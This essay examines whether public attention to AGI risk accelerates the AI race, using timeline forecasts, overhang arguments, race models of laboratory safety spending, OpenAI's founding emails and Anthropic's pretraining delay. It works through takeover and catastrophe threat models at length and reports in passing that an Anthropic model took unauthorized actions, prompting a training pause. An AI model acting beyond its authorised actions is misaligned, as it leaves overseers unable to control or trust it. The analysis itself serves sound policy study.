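By mid-2023, many prominent AI scientists and company heads had signed warnings about extinction, and political leaders were promising to examine the danger. Some people who shared the concern but thought AGI was probably more than ten years away worried that the warnings had gained attention too early.

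They imagined a 2028 in which AGI is still far off. AI has brought useful products and some everyday harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The alarm of 2023 looks silly, and the politicians who staked their reputations on it are embarrassed. The period of greatest danger is now beginning, and campaigners have to ask for support again from people who remember the 2023 alarm. On this view, early alarm does more damage when AGI is far off, because the warning has more time to look wrong.

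Others replied that even if AGI were twenty or thirty years away, AI would be doing remarkable things by 2033, so few people would dismiss the warnings of 2023. Harms would also keep people's attention on the risks, as when a chatbot appeared to have played a part in a user's suicide. But if AI is useful and chatbots behave well, the public may conclude that the people who gave the warnings were alarmists who tried to stop something wonderful. Anger about lost jobs or misinformation might not help either, since it could lead to rules that do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI.

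So far the evidence fits the replies better than the worry. After three years of widespread AI use, most Americans think AI is moving too fast. But this is a weak test, because the worry was about a world in which AGI is far off, and many forecasters now think it is close.

Campaigners risk their credibility most when they name a year. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this point in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Forecasters who name a year usually mean a median, the date by which they think AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Ord observes that most people instead treat it as the point at which they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because the scenario *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, reached a vast audience and many outlets reported it as a firm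 prediction, although it was meant to illustrate how things might go.

### How long each effect takes and how long it lasts

Some rules take far longer to put in place than others. A government can require companies to report their largest training runs without changing any hardware. For rules that rely on safety mechanisms inside AI chips, engineers must develop the mechanisms, governments must adopt them, and several more years must pass before the new chips provide most of the world's computing power. Campos and Ace warned that coordination among many parties is slow too. They concluded that anyone who expects AGI before 2030 and whose plan depends on such coordination should start building the coalition at once or work with parties that move faster. This conflicts somewhat with their advice against publicity, because it is hard to build a large coalition around a subject that nobody is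 discussing.

Attention also fades. If half of the interest that a campaign creates disappears every two years, a quarter is left after four years and about 3% after ten. If AGI is ten years away, a headline today therefore does little good unless someone turns it into something that lasts, such as an agency, a law or a field of research. Ord gives the example of AI governance, which the researcher Allan Dafoe was still trying to found as a field when they met about ten years ago, and which now has hundreds of practitioners. Harm can last in the same way, because an investor's passing enthusiasm can pay for factories and engineers' training that outlast it.

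Attention can also change when AGI arrives. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more money for the competing companies always brings AGI sooner. Suppose a law needs four years to take effect and AGI is five years away. If the publicity that wins the law also brings AGI forward by a year, the law has no time to work. If AGI is fifteen years away, the law still has ten years to work instead of eleven. Each lost month therefore does more harm when AGI is near, but publicity can probably move a distant date further, because new money has longer to accumulate and attract more.

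### Whether lost time comes back later

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from Campos and Ace. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), he argued that telling people what AI systems can do makes the world safer, even though it may increase investment. He thought this mattered most over the following few years, when the main danger was that AI would take humanity by surprise.

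His argument depends on an overhang, a stock of unused ideas or computing power that developers could exploit quickly once they decided to. If they neglect an easy improvement now, they can still make it when investment surges, and AI will then advance suddenly. Making the improvement now uses up some of the stock and slows later progress. Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day, by improving agents built from language models, would slow it by half a day later, though he was open to anything from zero to 0.9 of a day.

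He also thought that later days are worth more. As systems become dangerous, researchers can study real failures instead of imagined ones, and governments pay more attention. He guessed that a day when AI is very powerful is worth about twice as much as a day in 2023. If r is the share of a day that comes back and m is how much more a later day is worth, then one day of acceleration changes the total by

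r × m − 1

If half the lost time comes back later (r = 0.5) and later days are worth twice as much (m = 2), the acceleration does no net harm. If none of it comes back, a full day is lost. If half comes back and later days are worth four times as much, the acceleration gains a day's worth of useful time.

By Christiano's own reasoning, his half-day doesn't apply to AGI publicity in general. If everything that contributes to AI sped up by one day, AGI would arrive one day sooner, so r must average zero across all forms of progress. He thought r was above zero for software and well below zero for better and more plentiful chips. Publicity can attract money for research, power stations and chip factories at the same time. When it does, r is probably much closer to zero than to a half, and most of the lost time is never recovered.

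He had reasons for openness beyond this calculation. He made what he called a wild guess that sharing information about AI's abilities does five to ten times as much good as harm. One reason was that extra enthusiasm could achieve little more at companies already eager to build AI, whereas policy responds strongly to clear evidence. But he was writing about careful measurements of what AI systems can do, and a campaign that says AGI is coming may give people much less evidence to act on.

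A possible example of an overhang appeared in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted that this would show competitors where the company stood, but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that on a logarithmic scale the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast.

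LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the simplest explanation is a backlog. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up this stage of training. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and idle computing power within a few months. If that is right, delay at one company did lead to a sudden jump, which fits Christiano's argument. But AI may also be speeding up its own development, in which case the new pace could last after the backlog runs out.

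Progress during the slow years may also have been faster than it looks. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A company could make its models much more useful during that stage with little change in their pretraining loss.

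None of this settles how much of the progress lost to a delay is later recovered. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts a laboratory that pauses and then catches up to where it would have been with one that resumes at its old rate. It places the truth somewhere between these two cases but leaves the exact point uncertain.

Christiano sees the situation as far more urgent than he did in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that he now sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work is ready. The change fits his earlier reasoning. In 2023 he found acceleration tolerable because some of the lost time would be regained later, when time was worth more. If superintelligence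 may be a year away, that more valuable time is now, and little time remains in which to regain what is lost.

### Short races and long ones

Believing that AGI is near can also change how carefully developers behave, even if the belief is wrong. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this in a model where two teams work through W rounds to reach AI supremacy. Each round brings a small income, b, from products developed along the way, and the first team to finish wins a large prize, B. Careful teams pay a cost in each round. Careless teams move faster by a factor s, but face a probability p of a disaster that wipes out their gains. They may also be caught in any round, in which case they earn nothing from it.

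Han and colleagues then let strategies spread through a population of teams, which imitate more successful strategies more often. A team can always be careful, always be careless, or start out careful and then copy its rival's choice from the previous round.

The shorter the race, the more teams care about the prize relative to their income. In one set of examples, the prize is 10,000 and the income is 4 a round. Over 100 rounds the prize averages 100 a round, so winning matters far more than income. Over a million rounds it averages only 0.01 a round, and a team does better to protect its income. When the probability of disaster is 60% and carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, careless teams take over in short races and careful teams take over in long ones.

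In a short race, income and the cost of care are too small to matter, so the payoffs per round simplify to these:

- both teams are careful: each gets B/2W
- both are careless: each gets (1 − p) × s × B/2W
- one is careless: it gets (1 − p) × s × B/W, and the careful team gets almost nothing

The teams do better if both are careful whenever p is greater than 1 − 1/s. But care spreads only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s), because a careless team also takes the whole prize whenever it meets a careful one. With s = 1.5, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. When p is between them, all the teams would be better off careful but still end up careless.

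Suppose a campaign raises developers' estimate of the risk from 40% to 60%. In a short race they carry on as before, because 60% is still below the 78% threshold. In a long race, 60% is enough to keep them careful. If the campaign also convinces them that AGI is much nearer than they thought, it moves them from the long race into the short one and may make them less careful even though they think the risk is higher. Han and colleagues suggest that talk about how close AGI is could strongly affect the race, but their model doesn't include it.

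Their policy advice calls for more caution than the mechanism does. They advise governments to sometimes encourage risk-taking in long races when the risk is low, because faster innovation leaves the teams better off. But they measure welfare as the average benefit to the racing teams, which leaves out anyone else a disaster would harm. They find that most of their results hold when the racing teams share the damage, but this still counts only damage to competitors. With more than two teams, everyone ends up careless over a wider range of risks, because there is more likely to be at least one careless team that can win.

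### When influence counts for most

Apart from how attention affects the race, a campaigner may be able to achieve more on some timelines than on others. People often argue for concentrating on short timelines because few others will have time to help and the danger is greater. Someone who prepares for an early AGI can also change plans if it doesn't come, whereas someone who prepares for a late one may never get the chance. But some work takes years, such as building a movement or waiting for a young official to reach a position with any power.

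Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, in 2035 and in 2045. It argues that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how much a person can reduce the chance of a takeover and how good the future would be without one. Two Forethought researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying the chances of avoiding dangers such as an extreme concentration of power, a pandemic or a great-power war.

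| Automated AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

On these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than in 2027. Someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do more good by concentrating on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points there. The value is lower for 2045 than for 2035, mainly because the researchers expect China and other authoritarian states to have more influence by then. The method is more useful than the numbers, because Mia's estimates are three to five times as high as Will's, and Forethought admits that the short timeline could have ranked highest if the estimates had been made on a different day.

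Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately do the most good by focusing on short timelines. It thinks donors do better to focus on timelines closer to 2035, because money needs organisations that can spend it well. Public attention is more like money than labour, because it has no effect until somebody turns it into a bill or a research programme. By the same reasoning, a national campaign should do the most good if AGI is around ten years away, and a private briefing for someone who already has authority should do the most good if AGI is two years away.

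If timelines are very long, Forethought expects governments and other funders to learn about the danger and spend money on it without outside help. A campaign now would add less, because much of the attention would come anyway.

### How near AGI looks in late 2026

Forecasts from the last weeks of 2026 range from within a year to the 2040s. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He thinks AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field will follow by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind because AI had advanced so fast in mathematics, where a machine can check whether an answer is right. He argues that much AI research is similar, because a laboratory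 can test whether a new recipe trains a better model without a theory of why it works.

Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, whose timelines are near opposite ends of the range. They estimated the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. According to Patel, they agreed that either probability is high enough to need a serious plan.

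Both have moved towards earlier dates. Ord gives Erdil's median for the automation of remote work as 2045, and reports that earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo put a 28% chance on AI reaching the level of top experts before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His own median for it was 2038, and he put an 80% chance on it arriving in 3 to 100 years. These forecasts use different thresholds, so part of the disagreement is about definitions.

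### Acting on a spread of dates

A reader called alexrjl disagreed with Campos and Ace, arguing that nobody should have "a timeline" at all. He said the date of AGI is so uncertain that moving a median by two years changes the chance of AGI by any particular year by only a few percentage points, which is a poor reason to reverse a strategy. He was especially worried by gambles that look good only to someone overconfident about the date. Campos replied that large funders should plan for the whole range of dates, but that this is too demanding for individuals and small organisations, which do better to aim at a single date.

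This difference affects how much good attention does. In Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, AI at the level of top experts has a 28% chance of arriving before January 2029, 35% in the following presidential term, 13% in the one after and 24% after that. On those odds, a law that takes effect in January 2029 has a 72% chance of being in force before such AI arrives, and a treaty that takes effect in January 2033 has a 37% chance.

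Suppose a campaign produces one good result worth 10 and one bad result worth −10, and each counts only if it arrives before AGI. These values are invented, and they are equal in size so that only timing matters.

| What the campaign causes | AGI certain in 2030 | Kokotajlo's earlier spread | AGI certain in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law by January 2029 and a new state rival by January 2033 | +10 | +3.5 | 0 |
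| A treaty by January 2033 and a new company rival by January 2029 | −10 | −3.5 | 0 |

A planner who treats 2030 as certain sees a large benefit in the first row and a large harm in the second. With the spread of dates, the benefit and the harm are both about two-thirds smaller. If AGI is certain to come in 2040, every effect has time to happen, so their timing makes no difference. There is therefore no general answer to whether attention is better early or late. When AGI is near, the quicker effect matters more. Campaigners can influence which effect is quicker by asking for rules that an existing regulator can adopt soon and by avoiding audiences who could quickly fund a competitor.

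The spread also keeps slow projects worthwhile. On these figures, a treaty that takes until 2033 is better than something that pays off at once if the treaty's benefits are more than 2.7 times as large. Ord makes a similar calculation about writing a book, which needs about five years to have much influence. He saw only a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. He thinks the world as a whole prepares too little for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may prepare too little for a late one.

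Giving the full range of dates when AGI might arrive protects a speaker's credibility, but it makes the message easier to ignore. Ord worries that ministers who hear that AGI could come in two years or in thirty will plan for whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A speaker can make the message harder to ignore by giving the chance of an early arrival as a number and tying it to a measure that is useful whenever AGI arrives, such as outside testing of powerful systems.

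If Kokotajlo's November estimate is right and the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 is above 50%, a law that takes effect in January 2029 will probably be too late, and so will a rival that needs two years to catch up. Most of the effect of publicity would then come from people who can respond within months. They include engineers, executives and regulators who might insist on more care, but also the people running the companies that are already racing.

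## Can attention speed up a race that is already running hard?

How much harm publicity does in a race already under way depends on how much faster the companies and their governments could go.

### The saturation argument

In March 2025, as the US government collected public comments on its AI policy, people who worked on AI risk argued over whether to mention AGI in their submissions. One side thought that explaining AGI to governments would do little to speed it up and might make them more cautious. They reasoned that governments were already enthusiastic about AI, even though few officials believed in AGI, and were already doing most of what someone who wanted to speed up AGI would ask of them.

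Others had applied the same reasoning to companies in an earlier debate about campaigns to pause AI. They argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had the money and most of the talent they needed, so one more entrant could hardly make things worse. They also argued that a government programme might even slow the race by spreading researchers and chips over more projects. But in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting resources among more rivals raises the risk, which casts doubt on that last argument.

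Critics replied that attention to AI is far from saturated, so more of it could still speed up the race. They also pointed to the first warnings about powerful AI, from writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. Many readers concluded that nobody should build it, but a few concluded that they should build it themselves. Those warnings may still have done good on balance, because they also created the field of alignment research. But governments can do much more damage than start-up founders, and politicians are under constant pressure from rivals. Some governments would stay out of the race and others would try to win it. One supporter of a pause who made this argument put the odds that campaigning for a pause does net good at about even.

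This objection can hold even if companies are saturated, because governments have powers that companies lack. A US administration that took AGI seriously could probably control AGI development under existing law, either by treating AGI as military technology under export rules or by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It might not need the law, since few companies would refuse officials who visited and asked to follow their progress.

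Government control could lower the risk by leaving fewer projects, and so fewer chances for a reckless or malicious one to succeed. The United States and China might also agree to keep AGI from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. But government control could also turn a contest between companies into one between states that distrust each other, and give one government the means to rule permanently. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more they will care about having fewer projects, relative to who controls AGI.

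As a government learns more about AGI, the danger may also first rise and then fall. Officials who have barely thought about AGI may still slow AI down because voters fear for their jobs. Officials who see AGI as a decisive weapon are likely to race. Only officials who also see that it could escape their control have a strong reason to stop. The saturation argument fits a government that is already racing, since a further briefing can only push it toward caution. The same briefing could do serious harm in a government where nobody yet sees AGI as a weapon.

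### What attention did when there were few racers

In 2015 Google owned DeepMind, and no other organisation was seriously competing with it to build AGI. Emails between OpenAI's founders, made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, show how a competitor appeared. LessWrong's collection, *OpenAI Email Archives*, begins with an email Sam Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, could begin a Manhattan Project for AI with many of the top 50 or so researchers.

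A month later Altman proposed a mission of creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In a November 2015 email that OpenAI has published, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise humanity's safety. The founders announced OpenAI the next month. According to The Decoder, Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news.

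Altman and Musk knew about the danger and still chose to compete, much like Karnofsky's friend. But Altman first asked whether anyone could stop AI, and decided to compete after concluding that nobody could. He might have decided differently if a warning had also persuaded him that governments could limit AI.

Musk gave a simpler explanation in court in April 2026, saying that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was nursing "sour grapes". The jury rejected Musk's claims without ruling on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the trial didn't settle whose history was right.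 The emails are better evidence than Musk's testimony because they predate the lawsuit, while his testimony served his own case.

The emails can't show what would have happened without the worry, and commenters on the archive disagree about it. One thinks OpenAI would never have started without Musk, who gave it at least $38 million, and that his quarrel with Page dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had faced no real competition. Another thinks Musk and Altman wanted to do the most important thing in the world themselves and would have found some other fault with Google. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) offers some support for the second view, describing OpenAI's leaders as quickly becoming consumed by power struggles. But ambitious people can pursue many things, and the worry about AGI seems to have helped these two choose AGI.

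OpenAI's arrival seems to have prompted a quick response from DeepMind. Just before the launch, Altman wrote that he had heard DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to try to kill it (Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*).

DeepMind is a weaker example. Shane Legg, one of its founders, said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century, but he had already been interested in building AGI for a decade, so worry was at most one motive among several.

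Anthropic's case lies somewhere between the two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls that he entered AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medical research. He soon saw serious risks and wondered whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on how people built AI, and that a careful company could push the others to match its standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He admits that this strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "accelerates the field".

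Amodei entered the field because of AI's promise, but worry shaped what he did there. He was already a senior researcher at OpenAI and might have stayed and kept building powerful AI if he had worried less. Instead he left to co-found Anthropic, which turned one leading laboratory into two.

Tan saw a saviour premium in Amodei's reasoning, and Roger Dearnaley puts rough numbers on the same idea in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He supposes about an 80% chance that things go right if Anthropic hurries and a 60% chance if someone else does. On those numbers, stopping alone looks worse than hurrying, however frightening the remaining 20% risk is.

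In all three cases, worry had its effect through a few people who had money or rare skills. In 2015, two men exchanging emails could turn a field with one leader into a contest, but someone who became worried in 2026 would join a field that already has several leaders.

### How hard the race runs in late 2026

Spending on computing is the easiest measure of race intensity. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress in April 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend a little over $53 billion across three years (Chan, 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*).

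Companies that already spend huge sums may still be able to spend more. Microsoft's roughly $80 billion of AI spending in 2025 would have looked like a ceiling at the time, but a year later the four American companies planned to spend an average of about $160 billion each. Electricity may be a firmer limit than money. Chan cites an International Energy Agency estimate that American data centres will need about 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice what they used in 2024, and says the industry increasingly warns of a shortage. An exciting article about AGI can lead investors to offer more money, but companies would still have to compete for the same transformers and power lines.

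The companies are also close together. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Progress has sped up. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) dates a drastic acceleration to roughly that summer, and METR's analysis of OpenAI's data shows a sharp change in pretraining earlier that year.

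The US government already does much of what an accelerator would want. The Wire China reports that the wish to beat China to AGI was a significant motive for the Biden administration's AI strategy, including its controls on chip exports. Companies cite the fear of losing to China when they ask for power plants, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, the Union of Concerned Scientists accuses the administration of blocking regulation at home and pressing allies to weaken theirs. The saturation argument is therefore fairly strong for private spending and for friendly policy in Washington.

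It is much weaker for four other kinds of acceleration.

Attention could speed up the race by prompting a state-run crash programme. Private companies still build the leading American models. A government could concentrate chips and researchers by order, which private enthusiasm cannot do.

Anthropic released Claude models for national security customers in June 2025, won a Defense Department contract in July, and became the first company with a frontier model cleared for classified US networks. It still refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a paper from Fudan University. A government that came to see AGI as decisive in war would have more reason to press companies to drop limits like these.

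**New countries.** Campos's exemption does not cover governments that have barely discussed AGI. These governments no longer start from nothing, because Chinese companies publish the weights of strong models. Chan notes that teams from Japan to Africa already build on these models.

In September, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing some models to selected partners first, slowing other releases and pausing some training, although neither was stopping altogether. These precautions take time, and a more frightened company could drop them to move faster.

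### Does China race for AGI?

How much attention could still speed up the race depends heavily on China, and specialists disagree about what its government wants. Chan testified that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services, rather than to reach AGI, and their national plans reflect this. Some companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about reaching AGI, but the industry as a whole concentrates on cheaper models, wide adoption and robots.

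The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the United States and China have less reason to race if they want different things, and it thinks Chinese leaders are open to sharing what they have learned. It blames American talk of competition for making cooperation unthinkable to many people in US industry and government. An article in American Affairs agrees that Beijing measures success differently but considers it beyond dispute that Beijing wants international leadership in AI. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* accepts that the contrast between pursuing AGI and putting AI to wide use captures a real difference in direction, but argues that it hides harder questions, such as how well each country can spread AI through its economy and pay for it.

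Spending can't settle whether China is pursuing AGI. Alibaba's budget is small compared with American ones, which is consistent with China not pursuing it. But Chan also says that Chinese companies have less capital and can't buy the best chips, so China might spend about the same even if it badly wanted AGI. Published plans are only slightly better evidence, since a government could pursue AGI without announcing it.

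If Chan is right, China has the most room to speed up. Chinese leaders, like American ones, hear warnings that AGI will decide the balance of power, and those warnings could persuade them to move chips and money from factories to frontier models. A new national venture fund alone is worth $138 billion, and its key targets include robots.

American restrictions on Huawei, followed by the chip export controls of 2022 and 2023, convinced Chinese leaders that they had to make their own semiconductors, and Chan compares the resulting effort to the Manhattan Project. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held at least 90% of China's AI chip market, but in 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it. China was reacting to lost supplies rather than to an essay or a speech, so this is weak evidence about how easily words could have the same effect.

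A change in a government's aims takes time to matter. Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips in large numbers because they can't buy the best lithography machines. If Beijing made AGI its top priority tomorrow, it would still face that shortage. This limits the harm from raising AGI's salience if AGI is two years away, but not if it is ten.

American officials who believe that China is racing toward AGI have a reason to hurry. A careful speaker in Washington can weaken that reason by citing Chan's account and explaining that China's goals are uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states race less hard when they learn that they are far apart. American companies' models may be only months ahead, but if China is pursuing a different goal, such a short lead should be less frightening.

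### A model of three racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, estimates how much faster a race could still go. Gan models three laboratories during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering part of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gives a fixed 5% of its computing to safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between customers and capability research, which makes models stronger.

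More capability research brings the end of the takeoff closer, which improves a laboratory's odds of winning a commercial prize. It also leaves less time for safety research, which makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins them all. A laboratory accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls a hurdle:

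hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses if it arrives a month later.
- κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize.
- π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain.

Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the hurdle is a cumulative hazard (the running total of the monthly risk) of 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. The first term contains N because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second comes from the prize, because a laboratory that gets ahead raises its own odds of winning and lowers its rivals'.

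A common rule removes both distortions because it slows every laboratory equally, so none loses ground, and it reflects the whole danger. As a group, the laboratories would accept a month's delay if it cut the hazard by more than 0.25%, one thirty-third of the cut each would require while racing.

The three racing laboratories put 50% of their computing into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule they would put in 0.06%, take 69 months and face a 6% risk. At 0.06%, capability research has almost stopped, and the takeoff finishes only because computing doubles every six months in the model.

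Varying the number of laboratories shows where saturation begins. The single-laboratory row follows from the formula, because with no rivals the hurdle falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

| Laboratories | Computing for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
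| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The second laboratory shortens the takeoff by about 41 months, the third by about 10 and the fourth by about 3. A fifth makes no difference, because the laboratories have already put everything except the 5% for safety into capability research. So a warning that creates a second racer, as worry about DeepMind arguably did with OpenAI, shortens the takeoff by about twelve times as many months as one that creates a fourth. OpenAI started years before anything like this takeoff, so the comparison illustrates the pattern but doesn't measure the harm OpenAI did.

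Extra effort by existing racers matters even less. When capability research already gets 50% of computing, one more percentage point shortens the takeoff by 0.11 months, or about three days. At the 11% that two laboratories would choose, Gan's formula gives about 0.6 months. More money for the whole industry would also have a modest effect: if publicity gave every laboratory 10% more computing, with the shares unchanged, the takeoff would end about half a month sooner.

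Attention can also change κ, which is how much the laboratories think they gain by coming first. In the model, doubling κ pushes them to their maximum and shortens the takeoff by about 3 months, from 18 to 14.6. Halving κ has a larger effect, lengthening the takeoff by about 11 months, to 29.4, and lowering the risk from 75% to 49%. This is a better case for speaking up in a saturated race than the usual claim that more attention can't hurt, but it applies only to messages that weaken the belief that the first company wins everything.

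The model also shows why the remaining precautions matter. Suppose a scare about rivals leads every laboratory to cut safety research from 5% of its computing to 1.25%. Under Gan's assumptions, safety knowledge would grow three-quarters as fast, and the risk of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 89%. Most of that increase would occur even if nobody sped up, because the risk would reach about 86% with capability research still at 50%. By comparison, adding a fourth laboratory raises the risk by only 6 points.

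Restraint by one company reduces the risk less than a common rule would. If one of the three laboratories drops to 0.06%, the others slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This drop in risk is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. It commits them to safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so in the model each company gains as much from hurrying as before.

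### What a six-week delay buys

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its model weights. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where companies are only months apart.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, got a much smaller figure: in its model, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks. In Gan's model, a laboratory would lose about as much time by moving less than one percentage point of its computing out of capability research.

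Both descriptions can be right, because Amodei was talking about Anthropic's position among its rivals and Lifland was talking about when dangerous AI arrives. Six weeks can be enough for a company to lose its lead in a close race but barely change the arrival date.

Some readers doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that, after such a public statement, an employee would probably reveal it if the delay were fake.

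Anthropic also promised not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Amodei proposed that a law should require 60 to 90 days. Forecasters estimated how much time such waits would buy if they lasted throughout the takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
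|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). They explain that laboratories would carry on with the best model they were already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei hoped in September that pacing would buy "an extra year or two", but they conclude that his proposals would not.

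Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had thought Amodei's September essay proposed slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he revised that figure to 85.

Amodei says that no incident prompted the six-week delay, and nobody has shown that public concern caused it. If public concern did help, it gained a few days. A legal waiting period would gain months, but would probably need far more public support. In a race this fast, a small push in either direction doesn't change the date much, so these gains are small, and so is the harm from a little more investment.

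### How far to trust these numbers

Gan describes his numbers as an illustrative scenario, and some of them are inputs, not findings. He takes the 18 months, the 75% risk and the three laboratories from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and chooses κ to match his assumption that the laboratories use 50% of their computing for capability research. The 69 months is a result that depends on all of these assumptions.

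Lifland works for the AI Futures Project, and Gould and Bostock used its takeoff model. The three sets of estimates therefore share a source, which partly explains why they agree that small measures gain little time. Someone who doubts the project's picture of a rapid takeoff should discount all three.

Changing the inputs changes the results substantially but does not reverse them. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the takeoff still lasts 18 months when laboratories race. Under the common rule, they put 0.72% of computing into capability research, and Gan's formula gives a takeoff of about 48 months. The gap in risk between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the racing takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the common rule lengthens it to 84.

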